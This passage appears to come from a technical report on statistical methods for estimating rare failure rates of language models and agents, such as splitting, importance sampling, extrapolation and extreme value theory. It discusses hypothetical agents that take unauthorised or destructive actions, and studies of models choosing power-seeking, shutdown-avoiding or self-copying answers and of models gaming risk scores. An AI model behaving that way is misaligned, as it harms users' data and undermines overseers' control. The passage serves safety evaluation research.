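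This takes 6,000 runs, most of them partial. If the copies behave like independent draws, each fraction adds 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000), or 0.009, to the squared relative error, so the estimate has a relative standard error of about 23%. Plain testing would need about 18.5 million runs for the same precision. In practice the error is larger, because copies of the same run share a history.

Now suppose the agent can also lose the database by mistyping a path in an otherwise ordinary run that never reaches level 1. If this also happens once in a million runs, the true loss rate is 2 in a million. Only the first 1,000 runs could show the mistyped path, and in 999 out of 1,000 tests they won't. The tester then reports about 1 in a million, with a standard error that doesn't reflect the missed losses. In the one remaining test, the estimate jumps to about 1 in 1,000. As with the backup deletions that importance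 sampling missed, the estimate is correct on average but almost always too low.

Weighted Ensemble, the method that Liu and colleagues apply to language models, continues to sample from outputs that look harmless as well as those that look risky. It pauses generation at several points, groups the partial outputs by how close they seem to the failure, and gives each group about the same number of continuations. Suppose 990 of 1,000 partial outputs look harmless and 10 look risky, and each group gets 500 continuations. Each continuation in the harmless group has a weight of 0.99/500, or about 0.002, and each one in the risky group has a weight of 0.01/500, or 0.00002. The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the outputs that fail.

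Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is correct on average no matter how the tester groups the outputs. The grouping affects only how much the estimate varies from test to test. But if the failures give no warning, the method does worse than plain sampling because the tester has halved the number of ordinary outputs.

### Finding a useful score

To define levels, a tester needs a score that rises as a run gets closer to failure. Some failures have an obvious score, such as how close two cars are before a crash. But an irreversible loss either happens or doesn't, so the tester can't define intermediate levels from the outcome alone.

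Yang and colleagues point out that the ideal score is the probability that a run will end in failure, given everything that has happened so far. Before the run begins, that probability is the failure rate, so anyone who could calculate it would not need the test. Training a model to predict it is also hard because, at a failure rate of one in a million, the training data would contain only about one failure per million runs. In practice, testers have to choose a substitute score, and the accuracy of the estimate is limited by how well that score covers the ways a run can fail.

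In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman and colleagues studied how often a small model trained on children's stories wrote text that was very hard to read, using a standard readability formula as the score. The method starts with a complete output, cuts it at a random point and has the model write a new ending. It then accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that favours high scores. After many steps, hard-to-read outputs are common in the sample, and the researchers reweight them to recover their probabilities under the original model.

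With about 400 million generated tokens for each method, this walk through the space of outputs reached scores far rarer than any from plain sampling. But the estimates for the rarest scores are rough, and some changed by nearly 100% when the researchers doubled the length of the walk.

The highest-scoring outputs were also odd. One was mostly the syllable "ru" repeated dozens of times. The readability formula counts characters per word, so one very long word scores as extremely advanced prose. A search guided by a score finds whatever raises the score, which may not be what the tester wanted to measure.

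Such a walk can also miss failures that lie far from ordinary text. It found no instances of Yang and colleagues' test events rarer than 1 in 100,000, and they think this is because its small, local changes make it hard to reach an isolated group of failures. Dorman and colleagues themselves say that when almost no outputs have a property, the tester has to construct a smoother score that correlates with that property.

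### RareTrap and very long answers

The length of an answer is a much easier score to use, because it passes through every intermediate value. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used length to estimate how often random prompts make a model write at least 20,000 tokens. They also studied extreme repetition. Their method, RareTrap, needs only the model's answers, so they could use it on commercial models as well as open ones.

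The researchers first had to define a distribution of prompts. To generate each prompt, they drew 200 random numbers and converted them into 40 tokens using the internal word representations of a second model, called the surrogate. Small changes to the 200 numbers produce related prompts, so RareTrap can start from prompts that led to long answers and search nearby for ones that lead to even longer answers. At each level, it keeps the 10% of prompts with the longest answers.

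For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, set to a high level of reasoning effort, the steps were as follows.

| Length of the answer | Share of the previous level | Share of all prompts |
|---|---|---|
| At least 878 tokens | 10% | 10% |
| At least 1,719 tokens | 10% | 1% |
| At least 8,118 tokens | 10% | 0.1% |
| At least 20,000 tokens | 33.5% | 0.034% |

This took 3,700 prompts. Plain sampling with as many prompts would have produced about one such answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, at the highest effort setting tested for it, reached 20,000 tokens on about 1.3% of prompts, usually by spending the whole allowance on hidden reasoning and returning no visible text. The ten open models ranged from 0.13% to 100% with the same surrogate for all of them.

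These figures depend heavily on the surrogate. One of Nvidia's Nemotron models wrote at least 20,000 tokens on 54.5% of prompts when it served as its own surrogate, but on only 0.9% when a small Qwen model was the surrogate. Eshra and colleagues therefore describe the results as controlled comparisons, not as estimates of what users will see. Random token strings are also a very different operational profile from customers' requests. Eshra and colleagues checked the method against plain sampling in only four cases. The averages agreed in those cases, and the paper limits its accuracy claims to the range of probabilities they covered.

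The company could use the same approach to study runs that waste computing time. To study irreversible losses, it would need a score that rises before every kind of loss, and nobody has one.

### Measuring a failure where it is common

Developers often make a failure less frequent by fine-tuning, or training the model further on selected examples. If the fine-tune works, the failure becomes too rare to count. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, reverse the effect of the fine-tune until the failure is common, measure its rate, and extrapolate back to the fine-tuned model.

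They do this by changing the probability of each token:

log p_α = log p_before + α(log p_before − log p_after) + a constant.

Here p_before and p_after are the probabilities before and after the fine-tune, and the constant makes the new probabilities add up to one. Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model, setting it to 0 gives the earlier model, and values above 0 move further from the fine-tuned model. Suppose the fine-tune cut the odds of an insecure token against a secure one from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. Raising α by 1 multiplies the odds by ten, so they are 1 in 1,000 at α = 0 and 1 in 10 at α = 2.

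The odds of each token follow a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but the failure rate need not, because it adds up many whole outputs. In the experiments, the logarithm of the failure rate was often close to a straight line over part of the range. Earlier work by Pernice and Aranguri had fitted such a line to measurements at several values of α. ALE needs only one, because it can also obtain the slope from the failures it samples there. If P is the sum of the probabilities p(y) of all failing outputs y, then

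slope of log P = Σ [p(y)/P] × slope of log p(y).

The slope of the line is the average rate at which the log-probabilities of failing outputs rise with α, weighted by how often each output occurs. The tester can estimate it by calculating this rate for each sampled failure and averaging the results.

In one example, the researchers had fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model, to compare secret passwords without leaking information through timing. At α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 outputs failed, or 12%. If the slope were 1.6, extrapolating 5.5 units back to the fine-tuned model would give 1.8 failures in 100,000. A slope 10% steeper would give 0.76 in 100,000, so a modest error in the slope changes the estimate by a factor of 2.4.

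ALE was fairly accurate despite this sensitivity. The researchers compared 41 estimates with direct counts, and 37 were within a factor of three, including some for rates of around 1 in 10,000 or lower. Each measurement required grading about 1,000 outputs, whereas a direct count could require grading hundreds of thousands. All the tests used Qwen3-8B and short pieces of code.

### When the line bends

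A failure rate can't exceed 100%, so the line flattens as failures become very common. A slope measured there is too shallow, which makes the estimate too high. To stay below this bend, ALE first checks how far the model's outputs have shifted at different values of α, which requires no grading. When Reichherzer and colleagues measured one unit above the chosen point, only 6 of 35 attempts gave an estimate accurate to within a factor of three. When they measured two units below it, 29 of 35 did, and four gave no estimate.

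The line can also bend at the other end if there are several kinds of failure. Suppose a second kind has a probability of 1 in 100,000 at every α because the fine-tune never affected it. At α = 4.5, it would account for only about one failure in 12,000, so the tester would probably not see it, and it would barely change the slope. But in the fine-tuned model, it could easily be more common than the failure the tester meant to measure.

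Something like this seems to have happened in one of the experiments. Fine-tuning had taught the model to use a safe function for loading files. A direct count then found 8 failures in 100,000 outputs, all from programs that used the safe function but mishandled an error. ALE's estimate was about an eighth of that rate. At the previous checkpoint, the direct count found 5 failures, all of the same form, and ALE's estimate was within 14% of the count, but with so few failures that could be luck.

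Even so, ALE did better than reweighting the same outputs when the altered model rarely produced the failures that mattered. In one such case, reweighting gave an estimate of about 1% of the directly counted rate, while ALE's estimate was 31% above that rate. Extrapolation can include failures the tester never sampled, as long as they become rarer at the same pace as the sampled ones.

That condition is hard to justify for a long tail of failure kinds. If the company fine-tuned its agent against the 40 known kinds of unauthorised action, undoing the fine-tune would make those kinds common again. But it might not make the unseen kinds, which account for about half of the failure rate, any more common. ALE also needs both models' probabilities for every token, as importance sampling does.

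### Milestones in an agent's task

For agents, the natural intermediate steps are parts of a task. In 2024 Google DeepMind proposed a milestone method for estimating how often an agent could complete dangerous tasks, such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet as part of spreading to other computers. Testers divide the task into milestones that the agent must complete in order. For each milestone, they start the agent with the earlier ones already complete and measure its success rate, then multiply the rates together.

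If a task has two milestones, each with a success rate of 1 in 20, the agent completes the task once in 400 attempts on average. In 100 full attempts, a tester will probably see no successes, and about 95 attempts will fail at the first milestone and so provide no data on the second. Testing each milestone 100 times takes about the same effort, and in a simulation it reduced the variance of the estimate by a factor of 9.5.

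Other researchers tested the method later that year on ten tasks of their own, mostly using OpenAI's GPT-4o. They had the agent attempt each whole task and each milestone 100 times. When success required completing every milestone in order, the estimates agreed with the true success rates on nine of the ten tasks. When the researchers judged only the final answer, the method substantially underestimated the success rates, and its 97.5% intervals missed the true rate on seven tasks.

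The agent found ways to succeed that the milestones did not cover. In one task, it worked in marathons per hour instead of kilometres per hour. In another, it could skip a milestone and still have a 1 in 12 chance of guessing the right answer. These successes counted towards the true rate but not towards any milestone.

The estimate also depended on the starting state. On the one task where the method failed even under the strict rule, only 7 of 100 attempts passed the first milestone, and all seven were poor. Continuing from them gave an estimate that was too low. Starting from a solution written by a person gave an estimate of 4.3%, when the true rate was 1%. The chance of completing a later step depends on how the agent reached it, so a tester who prepares the starting state by hand may measure the wrong probability.

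Google DeepMind also proposed a fallback for milestones that the agent never completes. An expert chooses among several actions that the agent suggests, and the more help the expert gives, the lower the estimated chance of success. But even choosing the agent's first suggestion halves the estimate, so adding ten trivial steps to a task would divide the estimate by 1,024 without making the task any harder.

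### Harmful outcomes with many routes

An estimate of harm can leave out routes in the same way. The route described earlier, in which the agent deletes a customer's files while the backup is broken, leads to a loss once in 10 million runs. That figure is a lower bound on the total loss rate, since other routes can also lead to losses. Counting more routes raises the bound, but if there are thousands of rare ones, the company may list every route it can imagine and still account for little of the risk.

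It would be better to choose a step that every route has to pass through. If every irreversible loss began with an unauthorised action, then

loss rate = rate of unauthorised actions × probability that one leads to a loss.

The company saw 60 unauthorised actions in a million runs and no losses, which puts the second factor below about 5%. Multiplying the two factors gives a bound of 3 in a million, the same as the zero-failure bound, so the split alone has added no information.

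The factorisation becomes useful if the company can test the second factor separately. It could restore the state of each of the 60 runs just after the unauthorised action and continue it 1,000 times. If none of these 60,000 continuations ended in a loss, the average probability of a loss from those 60 states would appear to be below 1 in 20,000. But the continuations share only 60 starting points. If 3% of unauthorised actions led almost inevitably to a loss, there would be a 16% chance that none of the 60 was of that type. The company would then have an average of 18 losses a year, even though its restarts had produced none.

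The missing mass is also a problem, because about half of next year's unauthorised actions should be of kinds that did not appear in the test, and the company has no saved states for them. An agent could also destroy data through an authorised action, which would bypass the intermediate step. A barrier that the agent must cross in practice, such as a service that approves every permanent deletion, is a more reliable place to divide the calculation because its position does not depend on the company's guesses about the agent's behaviour.

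### Estimating without finding a failure

All the sampling methods above rely on finding outputs that fail or come close to failing. Some failures may be practically impossible to find this way, such as one triggered only by a particular phrase. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group that works on theoretical approaches to AI safety, wants to estimate the probability of such failures from a model's internal calculations instead.

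ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* illustrates the idea with a detector that flags an action as catastrophic only if 20 internal quantities are all too large. Suppose researchers find the model feature that raises each quantity, and each of these 20 features is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, all 20 are active together with probability (1/100)²⁰, or 1 in 10⁴⁰. Nobody could observe that event by sampling, but researchers can calculate its probability from the frequency of each feature.

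The weakness of this estimate is that it assumes the features activate independently. Suppose a rare instruction, present in one input in a million, activates all 20 features at once. Each feature would still be active on about 1% of inputs, so the estimate would barely change. But the true probability of catastrophe would be at least 1 in a million, 34 orders of magnitude higher than the estimate.

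For a whole network, ARC proposes starting with a formula for the distribution of inputs and calculating an approximate distribution for the values in each successive layer. The last layer is the detector's output, so its distribution gives an estimate of the probability of a catastrophe. The simplest version approximates these distributions with bell curves, while a more elaborate one describes each layer as a sum of independent features. But an approximation that fits typical inputs well may leave out a feature that matters only in a catastrophe, and ARC has not settled on a measure of fit that avoids this problem. The method also needs a detector that recognises catastrophes.

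Such reasoning clearly works in some cases where searching doesn't. ARC gives the example of a model that calculates SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into 256 bits. Finding an input that produces one particular output is computationally infeasible, but treating the output as random lets us estimate that output's probability at 1 in 2²⁵⁶, or about 1 in 10⁷⁷.

### Comparisons on small models

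Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested both approaches on language models with one, two and four layers. They fed each model random text from eight distributions and estimated how often a chosen token would be the model's most likely next token. The true probabilities ranged from 1 in a billion to 1 in 100,000. They limited each method to about 65,000 runs of the model, so plain sampling would almost never have produced the rarer tokens.

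The two importance-sampling methods changed the input text to make the target token more likely. The main alternative recorded the model's internal values just before it chose a token. It split each recording into two uncorrelated parts and combined every first part with every second part as if they were independent, so 65,000 recordings would yield about 4 billion artificial ones. A simpler alternative fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

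Both importance-sampling methods beat the recombination method, which beat the bell-curve method. ARC was still more interested in using internal values, because importance sampling can give a positive estimate only if it finds an input that triggers the event.

The ranking also depended on how Wu and Hilton scored the estimates. Their error measure is infinite for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. A tester assessing a real model would not know those probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison without this adjustment, using an error measure that allows estimates of zero. The importance-sampling methods often gave zero for the rarest tokens, while the recombination method tended to overestimate their probabilities.

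Parulekar and Liu also applied multilevel splitting to the internal values. Their score is the chosen token's lead over the most likely other token. This lead is negative until the chosen token becomes the most likely one, so it provides intermediate levels even though the event either happens or doesn't. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting did better than recombination on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, recombination did better because its errors were usually overestimates.

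A safety assessor might prefer overestimates, but recombination isn't guaranteed to overestimate for another model. The splitting method has a similar weakness. It samples internal values from a fitted distribution, and Parulekar and Liu traced some of its large underestimates to places where that distribution had the wrong tail.

Researchers have continued to study estimates that need no samples, using simpler networks. Parulekar and Liu describe work by Wu and colleagues (2026) on wide networks with random weights and bell-curve inputs, in which calculating the distribution layer by layer can work better than sampling, including for some rare events. A trained agent is much harder to analyse, because training creates dependencies between its internal values, and a harmful run may involve thousands of tokens and the responses of outside systems.

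## Extreme value theory and forecasts beyond the test set

A tester who has seen no failures may still have seen some runs come closer to failing than others. Extreme value theory uses the highest values in a sample to estimate the highest values in a larger one. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a thousand-year flood from a century of river levels.

### Two theorems about extremes

The first theorem describes the highest value in a sample. Suppose someone draws n independent values from the same distribution and keeps the highest. This maximum usually rises as n grows, so statisticians subtract a typical value and divide by a typical spread, both of which depend on n. Fisher and Tippett found, and Gnedenko later formalised, that if the rescaled maximum settles into a stable distribution, that distribution has the form

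G(x) = exp[−(1 + γx)^(−1/γ)].

This version of the formula appears in *EAGLE* (2026), a paper on detecting defects in manufactured goods. The shape parameter γ is positive when extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve, and negative when the values have an upper limit. When γ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−e^(−x)), the Gumbel distribution.

The Gumbel case is easy to derive for n independent values that each exceed x with probability e^(−x). All of them stay below log n + x with probability (1 − e^(−x)/n)^n, which approaches exp(−e^(−x)) as n grows. The maximum therefore rises by about log 10, or 2.3, each time the sample becomes ten times larger, and this regular growth makes a forecast possible.

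The second theorem uses every value above a high threshold u. If X is such a value, then for a wide class of distributions the excess X − u approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution, which *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives as

P(excess ≤ y) = 1 − (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ sets the scale, and ξ is the same shape parameter as γ. When ξ is zero, the excess is greater than y with probability e^(−y/σ).

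A small change in the shape ξ can greatly change the forecast. Suppose the company records what each run costs to put right, and 1,000 of its million test runs cost more than $100. If σ is $100, one run in 10 million would cost more than about $300 when ξ is −0.5, $1,000 when ξ is 0, and $20,000 when ξ is 0.5. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that the average loss in the tail is finite only if ξ is below 1. This matches the earlier condition for power-law losses, that the exponent a must exceed 2, because a = 1 + 1/ξ.

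### Choosing what to extrapolate

Both theorems require a continuous quantity, but whether a run failed is a yes-or-no outcome. A million runs without an irreversible loss give a million zeros, which contain no pattern to extrapolate. The company therefore has to measure something else, and there are three main candidates.

Money is the most natural choice for a business. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* fits the generalised Pareto distribution to the losses of a policy, the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. But most of the coding agent's runs cost nothing to put right, and a leaked password might cost nothing for months and then a great deal. The costliest runs in a test may also have little to do with the disasters the company fears. For example, a thousand small repair bills from broken builds are little help in estimating the cost of a destroyed database.

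Another candidate is a score for how close a run came to serious harm. *ANCHOR* (2026) scores the catastrophic risk of runs by agents that use the command line, on a scale up to 100. When a second model, acting as an auditor, tried to draw out harmful behaviour, 78% to 83% of the runs by Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash scored above 70, a range meant to indicate a risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. Such scores can rank runs but are hard to extrapolate, because they have a ceiling, the step from 70 to 80 may not mean the same as the step from 80 to 90, and nobody knows how often a run that scores 90 would end in real harm.

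The elicitation probability of a prompt avoids some of these problems. It is continuous, it means the same thing for every kind of behaviour, and its average over the prompts people send is the failure rate. Its main drawback is that measuring it may require many samples per prompt.

### From ten prompts to a forecast

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used elicitation probabilities from a small test to forecast the highest one in a much larger set of prompts. They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

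ψ = −log(−log p),

using natural logarithms. The score is −2 when p is 0.0006, 0 when p is 0.37, and 2.25 when p is 0.9. A probability can't go above 1, but the score has no ceiling, so a straight line through the scores never predicts an impossible probability.

Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. For a Gumbel distribution with location μ and scale β,

S(ψ) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(ψ−μ)/β)).

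When ψ is large, the inner exponential is tiny and S(ψ) is close to e^(−(ψ−μ)/β). Its logarithm is then a straight line,

log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

with a = −1/β. For some other distributions whose maxima tend towards a Gumbel, the logarithm is only roughly straight over a limited range. The bell curve is one of these. Its log S keeps bending downwards, so a line fitted to part of the tail gives forecasts that are too high further out. Jones and colleagues fit this line by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test.

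To forecast for n prompts, they find the score Q that one prompt in n exceeds:

log(1/n) = aQ + b, so Q = −(log n + b)/a.

The paper's printed solution has the opposite sign on b, apparently by mistake. Suppose one prompt in 100 scores above −2 and one in 1,000 scores above −1.6. Then a is −5.76 and b is −16.1, and the score rises by 0.4 with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts.

| Number of prompts | Score that one of them exceeds | Elicitation probability |
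|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.0 | 0.0006 |
| 1,000 | −1.6 | 0.007 |
| 100,000 | −0.8 | 0.11 |
| 10 million | 0 | 0.37 |

In a test of 1,000 prompts, even the worst prompt would produce the behaviour only about once in 140 attempts, which would seem fairly safe. Among 100,000 prompts, the worst would produce it about once in nine attempts.

The argument for a Gumbel shape is partly an analogy. Jones and colleagues note that a language model's error falls predictably as training continues, and suggest that drawing more prompts and keeping the worst is also a kind of optimisation. This analogy is a reason to try the line, but the main support has to come from how accurate the line's predictions are.

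The same line also forecasts the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a given level. In the example, about one prompt in 80 million would produce the behaviour more than half the time. The line can also be used to forecast the chance of at least one failure when the model answers every prompt once. This chance can be high even if no single prompt is very dangerous, because many small probabilities add up.

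The worst prompt may contribute little to a company's yearly total of failures. If the line in the example holds exactly, the riskiest 1% of prompts would cause about 36 failures per million prompts. Only about 4% of those failures would come from the riskiest 1 in 100,000 prompts, while nearly half would come from prompts between the 1-in-100 and 1-in-1,000 levels, which an ordinary test can reach. The forecast of the worst prompt is more useful when someone might find that prompt and send it repeatedly.

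### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiment, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, meant to draw out information about making or using it. They mostly measured the probability that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which they could calculate without sampling answers. They used 1,000 or fewer prompts to forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts, for two Claude models and their base models.

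The straight line had an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A bell curve fitted to all the test scores, which assumes that −log p is log-normal, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 250. The straight line gave an underestimate in 34% of cases and the log-normal fit in 72%. This is a clear advantage for the line, since a safety team would usually prefer too many warnings to too few.

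The line's forecasts were wrong by a factor of 50 on average, but 72% were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Larger tests gave more accurate forecasts, and 86% of those from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten. A company that relied on a single forecast would still have no easy way to know whether it was one of the bad ones.

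The line had a larger advantage in forecasting how many prompts would exceed a given probability, where it was off by a factor of about 6 and the log-normal fit by a factor of 2,000 to 11,000. Even a modest error in a score can greatly distort the estimate of how rare that score is.

Jones and colleagues also tried a more realistic measure on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled 100 or 500 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and counted those that contained a key piece of dangerous information. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were wrong by a factor of about 1.5, compared with about 3 for assuming that the highest probability in the test would not rise.

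In another experiment, on misaligned choices, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that give a model its role. They then gave the same model these prompts with multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts from the line had an average error of 0.05 for the highest probability of a misaligned answer, against 0.12 for the log-normal fit. The errors were 0.14 and 0.18 on questions where no system prompt in the test had made the misaligned answer more likely than the other. The two methods did about equally well when the researchers combined results over ten questions. The researchers acknowledge that a model's choice between two written options may not match what it does in an open-ended task.

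The coding agent would be harder to assess because no single sentence corresponds to a deleted backup, so the company would have to repeat each task many times. It could divide its million runs into 1,000 runs on each of 1,000 tasks, but a task with an elicitation probability of 0.0006 would show no failures more than half the time. The ten highest scores might therefore be quite noisy, or fewer than ten tasks might fail at all.

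### Forecasts for reworded requests

Angell and colleagues wanted to forecast risk without relying on one chosen sentence. They had used importance sampling to estimate the chance of any harmful answer to each of 7,725 prompts (25 rewordings of each of 309 requests). They put a random 30% of these prompts in a test set and used the estimates for that set to forecast the highest probability among the rest.

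If F(τ) is the share of prompts with an elicitation probability of at most τ, all n new prompts stay at or below τ with probability F(τ)^n. So

P(at least one exceeds τ) = 1 − F(τ)^n.

For example, if one test prompt in 1,000 exceeds τ, a set of 1,000 new prompts has a 63% chance of including at least one that does. Angell and colleagues report that such forecasts closely matched the results for the remaining prompts.

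The forecasts use the observed shares directly, without fitting a curve to the tail, so they can't go above the highest probability in the test. If no test prompt exceeded 0.3, the method would estimate a zero chance of any new prompt exceeding 0.3, however many new prompts there were.

The random split also made the task easier than forecasting for new users. Each request had 25 rewordings, and the chance that none of them landed in the test set was about 1 in 7,500. Almost every request in the second group had therefore appeared in the test set in different words. The experiment supports forecasts for new wordings of familiar requests but provides little evidence about new kinds of request.

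### Real users' prompts and a simple agent

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Will Schwarzer and Scott Niekum tested the ten-score line on a less uniform set of prompts, those that the WildChat collection marks as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven open models they tried, which had 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, they forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 and were wrong by 1.8 orders of magnitude, even with a line fitted to the 50 highest scores.

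This contrasts sharply with the 34% rate of underestimates that Jones and colleagues found. One likely reason is that they had a model generate all the prompts for a substance from the same instruction, while WildChat's prompts come from many people who wanted different things. A line fitted to fairly uniform prompts should be easier to extrapolate than one fitted to a mixture.

The underestimates are more striking because the method is biased toward overestimating. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* proves that the ten-score line tends to overshoot even when the true tail is straight. In a hundredfold extrapolation, the average forecast equals the highest score expected from 4.6 times the target number of prompts. Part of the reason is that the method treats the top score among M prompts as a 1-in-(M + 1) event, although on a logarithmic scale it is typically rarer. This bias probably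 accounts for some of the overestimates in the original experiments. Because of it, the forecast comes out too low only if the tail bends quite strongly or includes something the test missed.

Schwarzer and Niekum also applied the method to a small agent that crosses a grid to reach a goal while avoiding traps. They used the agent's regret as its risk score, meaning how far its expected result falls short of the best possible one. About 0.15% of the layouts contained many traps. A test of 96 layouts usually included none of these, but a later set of 1,920 included about three. As the researchers had intended, the forecast from the test was too low.

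The researchers then retrained the agent to make the forecast more accurate, which reduced the squared error by a factor of 14. Ordinary training for better results reduced it by a factor of 15, so the special training had no advantage on that measure until they corrected the forecasts for systematic error. They warn that a model trained on a risk score might lower the score without becoming safer. Nobody seems to have published a similar test on an agent that uses real software tools.

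### A failure mode missing from the sample

Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary of the work by Jones and colleagues, compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and predicting how cold it is further down. The main objection to the method is that the trend may change abruptly beyond the measured range. Many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops sharply, and measurements taken above that layer don't reveal it.

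Suppose the scores follow the straight line in the earlier example, but one prompt in 50,000 also triggers a separate failure mode with an elicitation probability of 0.9. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 2% chance of including such a prompt. In the other 98% of tests, the mode doesn't affect the ten highest scores, and the line forecasts a worst probability of 0.11 among 100,000 prompts. But 100,000 prompts have an 86% chance of including at least one that triggers the mode, so the true worst probability would usually be 0.9. The mode would also cause 18 failures per million prompts, half as many as the riskiest 1% of ordinary prompts.

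In the 2% of tests that include a dangerous prompt, that prompt's score of 2.25 is far higher than the others. Least squares then gives a much flatter line for log S, which raises the forecast for 100,000 prompts from 11% to almost 100%.

Schwarzer and Niekum point out that a more flexible curve, the generalised Pareto, can describe a bend in the tail but still contains no information about a failure mode missing from the sample. Using the top 50 scores instead of the top ten has the same limitation, because the extra scores come from more ordinary prompts.

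If none of 1,000 test prompts has an elicitation probability above one half, the zero-failure bound is that at most 3 in 1,000 prompts from the same distribution do, at 95% confidence. The fitted line puts the share at about 1 in 80 million, roughly 250,000 times lower. That difference comes entirely from the assumption that the tail continues along the fitted line beyond the test set.

The assumption looks doubtful for the coding agent. About half of its failure rate comes from kinds of failure that did not appear in a million runs, and a sample of 1,000 tasks would miss many more.

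### Whether many modes help or hurt

As with failure-free testing, only the total probability of the failure modes matters, so a long tail of them does not by itself make the forecast less accurate. Suppose the one dangerous mode were instead a thousand modes, each triggered by one prompt in 50 million with the same elicitation probability of 0.9. Together they would still account for one prompt in 50,000, so a test would include dangerous prompts just as often and with the same scores, and the forecast would not change.

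Having many failure modes can even make forecasting easier. If the modes overlap in both rarity and risk, no single mode determines the highest scores, and missing a few makes little difference to the forecast. The combined tail may then be smoother than that of a system with two or three very different weaknesses.

The trouble starts when the rarer modes are also the more dangerous ones. Suppose each mode has its own straight line. The combined share of prompts above a score is then

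S(ψ) = Σ exp(aᵢψ + bᵢ),

and the logarithm of such a sum is either straight or curves upward. The most common modes dominate at moderate scores, but the modes whose lines fall most slowly eventually take over. A line that fits well at moderate scores will therefore give forecasts that are too low further out.

For example, suppose a second mode reaches a score of −2 on only one prompt in 10,000, but its highest score rises by 1 with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, instead of by 0.4. In a test of 1,000 prompts, it would produce only a few percent of the high scores, far too few to notice. But the worst of 10 million prompts would have an elicitation probability of about 0.69, whereas the forecast would be 0.37.

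Safety training might produce this pattern. Developers can collect many examples of common requests and train the model to handle them well, but that training may barely help with unusual requests. The most dangerous remaining prompts would then tend to be rare. This explanation is plausible and fits the underestimates on WildChat, but those results alone don't establish the cause.

### What threshold checks can reveal

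Fitting a tail requires choosing the threshold where it starts. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* describes the usual trade-off, in which a low threshold provides more data but may include values that don't follow the limiting distribution. The standard check is to repeat the fit at several thresholds. If the estimated shape keeps changing, the data don't support extrapolation.

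Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, applied this and other checks to toxicity scores for the answers of four open models. The checks exposed problems with three results that would otherwise have looked publishable. In the first, a pilot test with 2,000 prompts seemed to show that adding random noise to one model's inputs made the tail of its scores much heavier, raising ξ from 0.69 to 0.97. With 30,000 prompts, the two values were 0.907 and 0.916. The pilot had passed a standard goodness-of-fit test, so a good fit does not guarantee a reliable estimate of the tail's shape.

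The second error came from a ceiling on the scores. The toxicity classifier outputs a probability, and the scores of the most toxic answers cluster just below 1. The fitted values of ξ were between 0.9 and 1.2, which suggested extremely heavy tails. A value above 1 implies an infinite average, which is impossible for a score that never exceeds 1. After Zhou converted the probabilities to log-odds, which have no ceiling, the estimates were between −0.18 and 0.

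In the third case, two of the models seemed to have different tail shapes, but only at one of the five thresholds. The estimates changed too much at neighbouring thresholds for the difference to be credible. Zhou recommends fixing the sample size, the scale and the rule for choosing a threshold before looking at the results.

These checks need far more than ten scores. For a large sample, the standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of values above the threshold. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.1 in ξ between two models takes about 1,570 such values from each model, or 31,400 prompts per model if the threshold is set to keep the top 5% of scores.

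With ten values, the standard error of the estimated shape is roughly 0.32 when the true shape is zero. In the example with scores of −2 and −1.6, fixing the shape at zero gave a worst probability of 0.11 among 100,000 prompts. With the same threshold and scale, that probability would be 0.01 if the shape were one standard error lower and 0.91 if it were one standard error higher. The standard error formula is only approximate for so few values, but this range shows that much of the forecast's apparent precision comes from assuming a straight line.

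The company could also check the forecast directly by fitting the line to 1,000 tasks and comparing its predictions with the results of another 10,000. This would reveal a strong bend in the tail, a ceiling on the scores, or a reasonably common mode that the first sample missed. A dangerous mode triggered by one task in 5,000 would have an 86% chance of appearing among the additional tasks. A mode triggered by one task in 50,000 would have only an 18% chance, but it would occur about 200 times in a year of 10 million runs.

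## Long runs, many copies and failures that occur together

Most of the calculations so far assume that runs fail independently of one another, but real runs often don't. An agent that goes wrong early in a run may keep going wrong, a large test may repeat a few tasks many times, and thousands of copies of one model may meet the same problem on the same day.

### From one action to a long run

Suppose an agent has a probability q of doing something harmful at each action. If the actions are independent, a run of L actions contains at least one harmful action with probability

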